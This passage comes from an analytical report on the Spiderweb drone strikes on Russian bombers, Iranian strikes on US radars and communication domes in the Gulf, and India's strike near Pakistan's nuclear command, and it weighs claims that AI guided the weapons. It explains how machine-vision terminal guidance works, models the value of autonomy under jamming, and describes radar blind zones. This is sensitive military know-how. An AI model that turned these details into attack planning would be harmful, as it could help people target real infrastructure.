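The Tu-95MS and the Tu-160 are heavy bombers that can launch nuclear or conventional cruise missiles, and both counted towards the limits in New START, the last American–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The Tu-22M3 can carry nuclear weapons too, but its shorter range kept it out of the treaty. Janes confirmed the destruction of seven Tu-95MSs, four Tu-22M3s and an An-12 transport. The SBU also claimed to have hit Tu-160s, but neither Janes nor OSW verified any Tu-160 losses.

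Starchak, a specialist on Russian nuclear policy writing for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that heavy bombers make up 12 to 13 per cent of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles. Losing seven of its 60 to 73 heavy bombers would then remove between 1 and 1.5 per cent of those vehicles. Missiles and submarines carry most of the arsenal, so the loss hardly affects Russia's ability to retaliate.

The A-50 is a radar aircraft that detects planes and low-flying missiles and directs fighters towards them. It does not detect ballistic missiles or send launch orders, so it matters much more to the air war than to NC3. Video shows drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50s. Starchak counts at least one as destroyed, but Janes lists both as only possibly damaged. They may not have been in service. Freuding said that after the attack the aircraft could no longer be used for spare parts, and at least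 one seems to have been missing engines.

Spiderweb therefore hit nuclear delivery aircraft and left the nuclear command system almost untouched. The 2024 radar strikes did less physical damage but were closer to the problem Acton described.

### The AI claim and its sources

In its annual report, the SBU says the operation combined operator control with "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms". It claims that some drones lost their signal and switched to AI to follow a pre-planned route, and that their warheads went off automatically when they touched their targets. No independent evidence confirms this. ArduPilot can follow a list of waypoints without machine learning, and a switch that fires on contact does not need it either. Winberg points out that the SBU could have given each drone the coordinates where a bomber usually parked and programmed it to land there and explode, which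 would have looked like AI to an onlooker.

Another part of the same annual report weakens the stronger reading. In it, the SBU says it is still "working on using artificial intelligence" so that drones can track and strike targets on their own after losing contact with the pilot. If the SBU had used such drones in June, the report would have been an obvious place to say so.

In the more dramatic story, engineers trained the drones to recognise bombers using old aircraft in a museum at Poltava in Ukraine. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, attributes it to Clash Report, a Turkish social media account. Winberg found that the account had given no source and that the SBU had never mentioned AI that targets particular aircraft. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) repeated the story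 with the words "reports suggest", and OSW described an AI-based guidance system as a fact.

Analysts disagree about what the footage shows. In *Operation Spiderweb*, the private intelligence company Grey Dynamics judges it highly likely that onboard AI controlled one drone's manoeuvres on its final approach. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2025) reads similar footage as a pilot coping with a slow connection, because the drones moved at about 10 metres a second, although a frame of that kind can reach 40, and one came down gently on a wing. He also thinks that in an autonomous attack the SBU could have launched twenty drones at once to overwhelm the defenders, since no pilot would have had to manage them, and would probably have chosen fixed-wing aircraft, which fly much further on the same energy.

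Weaver's explanation is simpler and fits the software on the screens. But the SBU could only release video that a drone had managed to transmit, so a drone that lost its link and flew on alone would have left no recording. The videos show that pilots flew many of the drones, but they cannot rule out that a few others completed their attacks using machine vision. *Ukraine Attack*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, takes roughly this position. It finds no direct evidence of AI guidance in the final phase but notes that Ukraine already had the technology in other drones.

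### How machine vision steers a drone

Engineers first collect and label pictures of the target from many angles and distances. They then train a neural network on these pictures until it can mark the same kind of object in new ones. Museum bombers would be useful for this because they have the same shape as those in service, and a photographer can walk around them.

In flight, a small computer on the drone runs the network on the camera's images several times a second to estimate where in the picture the target is. If the target is left of centre, the autopilot turns the drone left, and it keeps correcting until impact. The whole process runs on board, so it keeps working after the radio link fails. Usually a pilot picks the target on the screen and the software flies only the final stretch, where jamming is often worst and low-flying drones lose contact behind hills and buildings. In *Ukraine's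 Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found progress in this kind of partial autonomy but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Humans still made the decisions to attack.

AI could help a drone reach the target area on a long flight, even if a person chose the target and flew the last kilometre. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes AI-based software that lets drones navigate under heavy jamming.

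The best-known performance figure comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, whose CSIS research appears in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. She writes that one or two drones with AI guidance are often enough for a target that would otherwise take eight or nine. That would raise the success rate per drone from about 12 per cent to between 50 and 100 per cent. But she says only that this is "often" the case, so the figure describes how the systems perform when they work well, and it comes from short-range attacks at the front.

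The method has several inherent weaknesses. Fog, smoke and darkness degrade the picture, although a thermal camera helps at night. A network that has learned the outline of an aircraft may mistake a painted or inflatable copy for a real one, or miss a real aircraft under netting or clutter. A moving vehicle can leave the picture or disappear behind trees. Jamming does not affect the final approach, but earlier jamming may throw off the drone's navigation and leave it somewhere with nothing to recognise. Armies have little reason to publish failure rates for these conditions. The SBU did say that it was still trying to make drones find their own targets when contact is lost or the terrain is difficult.

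Most of these problems don't arise with a bomber on an airfield, because it is large, stands still on flat concrete and has a distinctive outline. It should therefore be among the easiest targets for machine vision.

### What autonomy adds when links fail

The SBU first put the number of drones at 117. That would mean 35 aircraft hit per 100 drones using the Ukrainian figure of 41 aircraft, 17 using the American figure of 20, and between 12 and 19 using the counts by Janes. Maliuk later put the number of drones at 150, which would lower the Ukrainian rate to 27 and the American rate to 13. These are not true hit rates, since several drones may have struck the same bomber and one truckload never took off.

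A simple model can show how much autonomy would have mattered. Suppose that 117 drones hit 20 aircraft when every link works, and that a drone that loses its link is wasted unless it can finish alone. Let j be the share of links that the defender jams, and r the accuracy of an autonomous drone relative to a piloted one. The expected number of aircraft hit is then

H = 20 × [(1 − j) + j·r]

The values of j and r below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

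| Share of links jammed | Pilots only | Autonomy half as accurate as a pilot | Autonomy as accurate as a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| 60% | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 20 |

Autonomy adds no hits when drones keep their links, but when jamming cuts 90 per cent of links, even mediocre autonomy multiplies hits by more than five. Bondar's figures fit the bottom of the table. If autonomy reduced the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two solely by rescuing those that had lost their links, then about four in five drones must have been losing them, which is believable on a front line full of jammers.

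The Russian airbases were closer to the top of the table. Winberg found that their defences were not prepared to jam mobile communications, and jamming satellite navigation alone would not have stopped the drones. The SBU claimed only that "some" drones lost their signal. On these assumptions, AI could have accounted for at most a few of the hits.

A second attack would be harder. A defender who has learned from the first will switch off the mobile towers around a base at the first alarm, which would cut every drone's link to its operator at once. The drones would then achieve almost nothing unless they were autonomous, in which case they might do nearly as well as before.

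### The cost argument

Press reports put the price of each drone at around $2,000, or about $234,000 for all 117. The SBU's $7 billion damage estimate is 30,000 times that, but this ratio is too high. Twelve destroyed aircraft would be worth about $2 billion at the average value the SBU's total implies. The cost should also include the trucks, the cabins, the bribes and a year and a half of work by agents and engineers, for which Ukraine has published no figure. If all that came to $10 million, the ratio would still be about 200 to one.

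Prices also understate Russia's loss, because the country cannot buy replacements. The last Tu-95s and Tu-22M3s left the factory in the early 1990s. Russia makes about one strategic bomber a year, so Starchak expects replacing seven to take at least seven years.

Guarding against a repeat also costs money. American University's *Ukraine's Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025) lists hardened shelters, dispersal across more bases and extra guards among the usual expenses after such a raid. Weaver adds the burden on civilian life. Russian ports handle more than six million containers a year, and any of them could now hide drones under a false roof. Police began stopping and searching trucks, and long traffic jams followed.

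AI would add little to the cost of the drones. Weaver, who builds his own prototypes, estimates that the electronics for an autonomous small drone cost about $200, and he suspects that Ukraine's drones already carried most of them. The SBU would still have needed software, training images and confidence that the system would work.

### What Ukraine needed besides drones

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* makes the strong form of the asymmetry claim, presenting cheap precision strikes as open to almost any state or militant group. Anyone could get the parts, but Winberg argues that drones alone could not have carried out the operation, and the preparations support him. Ukraine needed agents who could run a business in Russia for months without attracting suspicion and a way around sanctions. It also needed more than a hundred pilots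 who could fly despite a delay in the connection, and intelligence on where the bombers stood and which parts of them would burn. Three years of war had given Ukraine skilled drone pilots in numbers that few states could match.

Ukraine also depended on Russian mistakes. According to Starchak, Russia has about a hundred military airfields but only four suitable for permanently basing heavy bombers, partly because they need a 3,000-metre runway. For years the bombers were based at two of them, Engels and Ukrainka. Ukrainian drones attacked Engels in 2022 and again in March 2025, after which the command moved some of its aircraft to Belaya and Olenya, the two bases where Spiderweb did its worst damage.

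The bombers were also standing in the open. The defence ministry had talked of shelters since 2022 and promised them publicly in July 2024, but the model it showed the minister was a half-open fabric hangar. Starchak blames the lack of solid shelters on bureaucracy and a worry that hangars would slow take-off. He also thinks Russian planners assumed nobody would attack part of the nuclear force for fear of a nuclear reply. Kroenig and Massa call this protection deterrence through entanglement, and it did not stop Ukraine from attacking the bombers.

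Attacks on parked aircraft are much older than drones. In Vietnam, according to American University's article, assault teams with satchel charges and mortars got through American perimeters at Da Nang and Bien Hoa and burned aircraft on the ground. Those soldiers had to reach the planes themselves. In 2025 the drone pilots could stay in Ukraine, which removed most of the risk to them, but the operation still needed people in Russia.

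Better AI would reduce that need. Weaver estimates that autonomous fixed-wing drones could take off from about 50 kilometres away, which would give a truck driver far more places to stop and the police far more ground to search. The attackers could also do without the mobile network and most of the pilots, but someone would still have to get the drones into the country and find the bombers. This supports Su and colleagues' claim as a forecast, since AI could make such attacks feasible for states with fewer skilled people than Ukraine. Their description of what had already happened in 2025 goes further than the evidence.

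### Moscow's response and the bomber bases

Russia's defence ministry acknowledged attacks on airfields in five regions and fires on several aircraft in Murmansk and Irkutsk, but claimed to have repelled most of the attacks, DW reported. On 4 June Putin told President Trump by telephone that Russia would have to respond, according to Trump's account in StratNews Global. Within days Russia launched a large missile and drone raid on Ukraine, which the Ukrainian air force said included a Tu-160. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although the Ukrainian attack on its airfields arguably met a condition for nuclear use in its published doctrine.

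Starchak concludes that attacks like this will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war. He argues that Russia made its bombers conventional weapons, and therefore legitimate targets, by using them to launch conventional missiles at Syria and Ukraine. One case cannot prove a general rule, but his reasoning helps explain Russia's restraint. Video from Olenya shows a drone flying beneath a Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile, on the wing of a Tu-95. Moscow could easily see why Ukraine wanted to destroy that aircraft, but the reason for attacking a missile-warning radar near Kazakhstan was much harder to guess.

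Russia moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases after the attack, according to press reports, though the former intelligence analyst Frank Ledwidge cautioned that some of the movement might have been routine. Spreading the fleet out makes it harder to destroy in one raid but also harder to assemble for a mass missile launch. Freuding saw no immediate relief for Ukraine, since Russia still had 90 per cent of its bombers. Russia's other options are limited. Keeping bombers in the air wears out crews and aircraft, and keeping them ready to take off at short notice, Starchak notes, would require better missile warning than Russia has. Russia's weak warning network therefore also leaves its bombers exposed on the ground.

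Starchak is more concerned about the long term. He expects Russia may make up for lost bombers with more missiles or submarines. New START, which might have kept such changes visible, ended in February 2026. He also warns that similar operations could target submarines in port or missile units at known locations. Those forces matter far more than the bombers to Russia's ability to retaliate, and an attack on them would be much harder to explain as self-defence against air raids.

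## Iran's strikes on American warning radars and communication terminals, 2025-2026

Iran, like Ukraine, has no nuclear weapons and has attacked the sensors of a nuclear-armed state. In June 2025 an Iranian missile destroyed an American satellite-communication terminal in Qatar. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit missile-defence radars and communication domes in the Gulf states and Jordan. The largest target, a radar in Qatar, belongs to Qatar, and the curve of the Earth blocks its view of the Russian and Chinese missiles that the American nuclear-warning network exists to detect. Press reports nevertheless often described the radar as part of that network.

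### One missile at Al Udeid, June 2025

On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, the air base in Qatar that houses the forward headquarters of US Central Command, in retaliation for the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump said that Iran had fired 14 missiles, and that defences had shot down 13 and let one go because it was heading in a "nonthreatening" direction.

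One missile hit a dome at Al Udeid air base covering a $15 million satellite dish, which the Air Force had installed by 2016 for secure communications. *Iran hit dome on US air base in Qatar in June attack* (Gambrell) compares pictures from the satellite company Planet, which show the dome standing on the morning of 23 June and gone by 25 June. A neighbouring building had some damage, and the rest of the base looked almost untouched. Hours after the Associated Press published the story, the Pentagon confirmed that a ballistic missile had hit the dome, but it called the damage minimal and the base fully operational. The images do not support an earlier claim by an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader that the attack cut Al Udeid's links to every other American base.

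It is impossible to tell from a single hit whether Iran aimed at the dome. The attack as a whole was largely a signal. Iran notified Qatar beforehand, the Americans had already moved their aircraft away, and the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that Iran wanted to restore deterrence without further escalation. Trump called the attack a "very weak response" and thanked Iran for the early notice. A ceasefire soon followed.

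### The AN/FPS-132 in Qatar

Iran gave no such notice in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a large air campaign, which Washington named Epic Fury, and Iran attacked the radars that help shoot down its missiles.

The biggest was an AN/FPS-132, a building with three faces that steer their beams electronically and together cover 360 degrees. Physicist George Lewis's *U.S. to Sell Large Early Warning Radar to Qatar* (Mostly Missile Defense, 2013) explains that this type of radar uses fairly long radio waves, which let it track many objects thousands of kilometres away. But it can only measure distance to within about 25 metres, too coarsely to pick out a warhead among decoys and debris. In a missile defence, it finds incoming missiles early so that smaller AN/TPY-2 radars, which use much shorter waves, can concentrate on identifying the warhead and guiding interceptors to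 it.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls Iran's long-range missiles, announced on the afternoon of 28 February that it had struck the radar with a missile, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Blinding US Eyes in the Middle East*. A Planet image released on 3 March confirmed that the radar had been hit. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* cites Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who pointed out debris from one face on the roof of the main building and water left from firefighting. The damaged face points north, towards Iran.

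The IRGC's announcement and the Israeli news site Ynet both date the strike to 28 February, which is more likely than the March date implied by an April article in The Aviationist (2026). The Aviationist also placed the radar at Al Udeid, but coordinates that a social media account posted in June 2025 put it about 65 kilometres north of the base, so the hit is very unlikely to have been a stray shot at the runway.

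The weapon is harder to identify. The IRGC spoke of a missile, and TurDef's *Iran strikes AN/FPS-132 early warning radar in Qatar* (2026) described medium-range ballistic missiles as likely, with drones used to complicate the defence. Ynet reported assessments that it was probably a drone. Iran fired 112 missiles and 41 drones at Qatar in the first five days, according to figures from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies that Ynet published, so a missile seems more likely before considering the damage. But an Iranian ballistic missile usually carries several hundred kilograms of explosive, and the satellite image shows one broken face on a building that is still standing. A drone carrying a few tens of kilograms fits that damage better. This judgement rests on images, since neither Qatar nor the United States has published an account of the strike.

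It is also unclear how much of the radar still works. Ground photographs that Al Jazeera published in April show burnt components and wiring, and the damage looks worse in them than in satellite images. Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* noted that the other two faces might still operate if the equipment inside survived. The Israeli analyst Ron Ben-Yishai wrote in Ynet in early March that the strike had not completely disabled the radar and that repairs with American spare parts were under way. He thought the strike had shortened the warning of Iranian launches towards Israel and Jordan, but that the radars on American destroyers made up for this. The batteries defending Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had a bigger problem, because they are much closer to Iran and have less time to fire.

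### The AN/TPY-2 radars and the communication domes

The AN/TPY-2 radar is the main sensor of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles high above their targets. Manufacturers had built only 16 of them by March 2026, at around $250 to $300 million each. Iran attacked four sites that had one, and hit satellite terminals at several bases at about the same time.

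| Site | Target | What the images show | State of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muwaffaq Salti, Jordan | AN/TPY-2 | Wreckage at the radar's position | Probably destroyed |
| Al Ruwais, UAE | AN/TPY-2 | At least three impacts around the radar area | Reportedly destroyed at one of the two Emirati sites |
| Al Sader, UAE | AN/TPY-2 | Three impacts, in a similar pattern | Unclear |
| Near Prince Sultan Air Base, Saudi Arabia | AN/TPY-2 | Smoke, and a charred tent that had sheltered the radar | Unclear |
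| Fifth Fleet headquarters, Bahrain | Satellite terminals | Wrecked domes | Destroyed |
| Camp Arifjan, Kuwait | Domes | At least three hit | Damaged or destroyed |
| Ali Al Salem, Kuwait | Domes and nearby structures | Several hit | Damaged or destroyed |

The evidence is strongest for Jordan. CNN obtained images of the wrecked site, and the Wall Street Journal then reported that the American military was rushing to replace the radar, which suggests the damage was serious. A close-up photograph of the wreck also spread online, but TWZ could not verify it and warned that it might be AI-generated. In Saudi Arabia, the IRGC announced an attack on the battery near Riyadh on 3 March, but a satellite picture shows smoke rising from the radar site on 1 March. Iran may have announced the strike late or struck twice. It is also unclear whether the radar was in the tent when the tent burned.

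A video from 28 February shows a drone flying into a large white dome in Bahrain. Early posts claimed that the dome held an AN/TPS-59 missile-defence radar, but images obtained by the New York Times suggested that the drone had hit satellite terminals. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* identifies them as AN/GSC-52Bs, used for high-capacity communications. Radars and satellite dishes often sit under the same kind of dome, so a hit on a dome does not by itself show that Iran destroyed a warning sensor.

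Independent pictures became scarce after Planet, at the U.S. government's request, withheld images taken after 8 March. Washington Post reporters therefore checked 128 pictures from Iranian state-affiliated media against images from a European satellite. They confirmed 109, set 19 aside as inconclusive and found no sign of manipulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a reprint of the Post's analysis, reports 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American sites. A military spokesperson disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive but gave no specifics.

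Iran had an ordinary military reason to strike the radars first. Without them, defenders have less time to aim and may waste interceptors or miss. The IRGC had practised such a strike on a mock AN/TPY-2 in a July 2020 exercise. Acton's "incidental attacks" are made for the same reason, and the Iranian strikes support his view that the temptation to make them is strong. Whether the strikes also carried the nuclear risk he described depends on what the sensors were for.

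### Was the Qatar radar part of the American nuclear warning system?

The Pentagon's sale documents describe the radar as part of Qatar's own defences, although Ynet described it as operated by the US Space Force and TurDef called it part of the backbone of America's global missile-warning network. In a Federal Register notice (2013), the Pentagon told Congress that Qatar wanted to buy the radar, would absorb it into its own armed forces and would depend less on American troops as a result. The Department of Defense's *36(b)(5)(C) Arms Sales Notification* (2016) reported a change to a longer-range version, able to detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometres away, and called it a component of Qatar's planned air and missile defences.

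Americans are nevertheless closely involved. The US Air Force managed the construction contract. In Newell's *Hanscom awards $1 billion for Qatar’s new radar*, an Air Force press article, an officer said the radar would improve Qatar's ability to work with American forces in the region. Shephard Media's *Raytheon obtains another QEWR contract modification* reports that the American manufacturer has a support contract through the end of 2026, with some of the work in Doha. The Pentagon also classified the radar's data as secret but releasable to Qatar, which implies that the United States handles the data too. The Aviationist concludes that Qatar owns the radar and that both countries' personnel probably work on it, which seems right.

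The radar is part of NC3 only if it helps Washington detect a nuclear attack, so American access to its data is not enough. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed assigns the warning of North America to radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain. It is older than the Qatar radar, so the omission proves little, and the radar's location and coverage are better evidence.

The simple formula used for Armavir works only over fairly short distances. For longer ones, the lowest height at which a radar with a level beam can detect anything is

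h = R·(1/cos(d/R) − 1)

where d is the distance along the ground, R is the Earth's radius of 6,370 kilometres, and d/R is an angle in radians. Russia's southern silo fields, near Saratov and Orenburg, are about 2,900 kilometres north of the radar, so it can detect nothing below about 720 kilometres there. A missile bound for the United States flies north, away from Qatar, and the hidden zone grows faster than the missile climbs. A thousand kilometres further on, the lowest detectable height is about 1,400 kilometres, and an intercontinental missile normally peaks at around 1,200. The bending of radio waves lowers these figures somewhat, while the upward tilt of a real beam raises them. Either way, the missile never enters the beam. China's silo fields are more than 4,000 kilometres away, and their missiles would also fly north, so the radar would not detect those either.

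Losing the radar therefore had almost no effect on American warning of a Russian or Chinese attack. The radar could have detected a missile fired at the United States from Iran, but Iran has no nuclear weapons and has never tested a missile with that range, and the SBIRS satellites would still detect the launch. The United States may have lost some ability to track satellites. Lewis had suggested that the radar's data could help with this because the American space-tracking network had no large radar in the region. In Mostly Missile Defense's *More on Early Warning Radar to Qatar* (2013), he added that he could see little other use for the radar's south-facing side.

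The press's mistake is understandable because the radar has the same designation as the ones in California, Greenland and Britain, and TWZ's warning about losing sensors that verify a nuclear strike applies to those. The AN/TPY-2s had even less to do with nuclear warning, since their task in the Gulf was to guide interceptors.

The communication terminals' importance to nuclear command is harder to judge. They carried secure traffic for American headquarters, some of which might have mattered in a nuclear crisis. But the order to use nuclear weapons travels by AEHF satellites and several other routes, while an AN/GSC-52B terminal handles large volumes of routine military data. No published report connects the terminals Iran hit with nuclear forces.

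### Satellite pictures, AI and Iranian targeting

The most specific claim about AI concerns MizarVision, a Chinese company founded in 2021 in which the Chinese government has a 5.5 per cent stake. It uses software to find and label aircraft, ships, air defences and radars in satellite images, and posts some of the results for free. Zwartz and Calderwood (2026), in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, quote a source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency who said the IRGC followed the posts and that they would have helped it rank its targets. Another American government source confirmed the assessment.

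The timing suggests a possible link between MizarVision's images and Iran's strikes. The company posted labelled images of Prince Sultan Air Base at least six times in the week before the war, including one that showed the Patriot air-defence batteries. Iran attacked the base within 48 hours of the last post. MizarVision had also released an image, dated 16 February, of the newly arrived THAAD battery in Jordan.

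But Iran would have attacked the main American bases anyway, so a strike that followed a MizarVision post is weak evidence that Iran used the company's images. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* found no confirmed evidence in March that it had. Washington has since imposed sanctions on MizarVision. The State Department's *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026) describes the company as having published open-source images of American activity, but accuses two others, Earth Eye and Chang Guang, of supplying Iran or collecting images at its request. The announcement does not mention AI.

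Kyiv Post's *Iran Used Chinese Satellite to Target US Bases, Investigation Finds* cites leaked documents, obtained by the Financial Times, indicating that the IRGC acquired a Chinese-built satellite in late 2024 and used it to watch American bases before and after strikes. The Washington Post reported that Russia also supplied Iran with intelligence.

Automatic labelling could still have saved Iranian analysts time. The radar in Jordan is the best candidate, because it had been there for only a few weeks, whereas the AN/FPS-132 had stood in the same place for years. But the Jordan radar was part of a THAAD battery, a conspicuous group of six launchers, a radar and generators, and New York Times journalists also had an image of it by 21 February.

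No published evidence shows AI guiding the Iranian weapons in flight either. Preset coordinates would have been enough, as with the Voronezh radars. A weapon can also home in on a working radar's radio emissions, which requires a suitable receiver but no machine learning. TWZ estimates that even a grenade-sized charge could disable one of these radars.

Iran's strikes succeeded through numbers in some places and accuracy in others. In the first five days, it fired about 1,500 drones and nearly 600 missiles at six Arab states, according to figures published by Ynet. The United Arab Emirates alone faced 941 drones. By 8 April the defenders had used at least 190 THAAD interceptors, about half of the American prewar stock, and 1,060 Patriot interceptors, over two-fifths of the stock, according to an estimate quoted by the Washington Post. Jordan faced only 36 drones and 13 missiles in those five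 days, but Iran still hit the radar there. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Iranian pictures for the Post, saw "no random craters indicating misses". Iran chose which pictures to release, so they may overstate its accuracy, though the Post's reporters also found ten damaged structures that the pictures did not document.

The use of AI is better documented on the American side. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite, drone and radar data, find Iranian targets and suggest which unit should attack them. Iran's campaign is good evidence for SIPRI's point that a weaker state can now damage expensive sensors, but it does little to show that such a state needs AI to do so.

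### Why Washington did not treat the strikes as nuclear

The United States responded with conventional military and economic measures. Commanders moved most personnel out of range, the Fifth Fleet's headquarters relocated to Florida, and the military sent for a replacement radar. The air campaign continued, and experts told the Washington Post that the Iranian attacks had not significantly limited it. The United States sanctioned the satellite companies in May, and in August the State Department's *United States Implements Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced more sanctions against people who had enabled attacks on American forces. There are no reports of a nuclear threat or a change in nuclear alert in response to the strikes, even though the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review had listed attacks on warning systems as possible grounds for nuclear use.

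American officials have not explained this publicly, probably because the question hardly arose. Iran could not have been preparing a nuclear first strike. It had an obvious reason to hit the radars, since American and Israeli aircraft were bombing it and the radars helped to stop its retaliation. The United States also had ample conventional means to respond.

Russia's help to Iran might have complicated matters, but the loss of the Qatar radar would not have helped Russia carry out a nuclear attack, because the satellites and radars that detect Russian missiles were still working.

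These strikes differ from the 2024 case in Russia largely in their distance from the homeland. Armavir is on Russian soil, about 1,200 kilometres from Moscow, and losing warning time there could leave the Russian leadership less time to respond. Qatar is some 11,000 kilometres from Washington, and the strikes there reduced warning time for troops and cities around the Gulf. Distance is only a rough guide, though, because the radars in Greenland and Britain are also far from Washington, and an attack on either would reduce its warning of a nuclear strike.

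## India's missile strike near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, May 2025

On 10 May 2025 India fired missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, the garrison city where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. The base is less than two kilometres from the organisation that runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India has nuclear weapons, unlike Ukraine and Iran, so Pakistan had more reason than Russia or the United States to mistake an attack for the start of a nuclear one, as Acton feared. SIPRI's researchers also cite the attack as an example of the use of AI-guided missiles.

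### From Pahalgam to Rawalpindi

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure and avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that night. The political scientist Christopher Clary reviewed the evidence in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) and found support for up to four losses.

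Both sides used weapons they had never used against each other. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, apparently including the BrahMos, a supersonic missile it developed with Russia. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and both countries sent armed drones. Clary found no evidence that either side flew a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace.

BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a reprinted Reuters reconstruction, covers the last night of the fighting. A man living beside Nur Khan air base heard the first explosion at 2:09 a.m. on 10 May. Indian missiles also hit two other major air bases. Indian officials said Pakistan had attacked at least 26 places in India in the early hours, while Pakistan said it fired only after India had hit its bases. By 5 a.m. Pakistan had announced its own operation against Indian air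 bases.

About two hours later, Pakistani officials told journalists that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. Later that morning, the defence minister said that nobody had scheduled one. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was phoning both governments, and President Trump announced a ceasefire about twelve hours after Pakistan's operation began.

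The strike on Nur Khan probably made an existing American diplomatic effort more urgent, though news reports often say it alarmed Washington into acting. According to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, the New York Times reported that American officials became particularly concerned after the strike. But the Reuters account shows that Vice President Vance had already urged India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to de-escalate.

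### What the missiles hit

The organisation near the base is the Strategic Plans Division (SPD). According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) profile *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*, it is the secretariat of the National Command Authority and administers the authority's policies for all of Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. NTI lists the SPD's location as Islamabad, the capital, which adjoins Rawalpindi. Reuters put it just over a mile from Nur Khan. Army headquarters is also nearby.

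Descriptions of the damage differ, but all place it inside the air base. A Pakistani security official who visited the next day said the attack had taken out two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, which was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer said India had hit an operations command centre. Satellite pictures in NDTV's *Pak Rebuilds Nur Khan Base Section Destroyed By India During Op Sindoor* (2025) show two destroyed tractor-trailers and heavy damage to the buildings beside them. A Washington Post analysis, carried in Daily Excelsior's *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure*, describes two damaged "mobile buildings" that the air force used. Such trailers could have housed a command post, which would fit the Indian account, but no published evidence establishes what was in them.

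By 23 May the whole complex around the trailers was gone. ThePrint reported that the imagery analyst Damien Symon took this as a sign that the damage might have been wider than it first looked. But Pakistan had cleared the site by 17 May, so its own crews may have pulled down some of the buildings. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed in December 2025 that the attack had damaged the base and injured personnel, according to The Hitavada's *Pak’s Foreign Minister confirms India’sstrikes on Nur Khan Air Base in May* (2025).

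There is no sign that India hit the SPD or tried to. Its weapons were accurate enough to destroy two parked trailers, so they are very unlikely to have missed by more than a kilometre and a half. India also damaged at least six airfields that day, including damage to two runways and three hangars, which looks like a campaign against the Pakistani air force.

It is less clear whether Indian planners considered how the SPD would see the strike. According to The Express Tribune, a former American official familiar with Pakistan's nuclear posture said that Pakistan has long feared a decapitation strike, an attack that destroys its nuclear command before it can order retaliation. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have perceived the attack as more dangerous than India intended.

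### The source of the AI claim

Su and colleagues state as fact that the BrahMos missiles India launched in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. The only source they cite is *Crisis by Confusion*, an essay for the Center for International Strategic Studies, a Pakistani institute. The essay's author, Zahir Kazmi, is a retired brigadier and the arms control adviser at Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (SPD).

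Kazmi's essay does not support its conclusion that the BrahMos has "AI-enhanced guidance", which SIPRI's researchers repeated. Earlier in the essay, he writes that upgrades such as route optimisation and automated target recognition are "reportedly being explored" for the missile, but he does not name the reports. He then discusses what Pakistan would face "if" such software had fully reached the missile's mission planning.

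The missile's manufacturer, BrahMos Aerospace, makes weaker claims about AI. Its product page, *Brahmos Missile*, mentions a guidance system with "advanced embedded software", which could describe almost any modern missile. In Grover's interview, *BrahMos Aerospace Deputy CEO On The Missile’s Decade Of Technological Dominance*, the company's deputy chief executive spoke of better algorithms for precise hits and for deceiving the enemy. Some of those algorithms might use machine learning, but he did not say so. Three weeks after the strike, the company's head spoke publicly about AI, but he was discussing modern warfare in general, according to BrahMos Aerospace's *BrahMos Chief stresses tri-sector collaboration to equip Navy cadets for tech-driven warfare* (2025).

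*BrahMos*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the most specific independent description of the missile's guidance. Against land targets, the missile uses inertial navigation and satellite positioning, and a radar in its nose guides the final approach. None of this requires machine learning, unlike the image recognition that some Ukrainian drones use. The seeker software is secret, so India could have added AI without disclosing it. But the target was a fixed base, so the missile needed little more than its coordinates.

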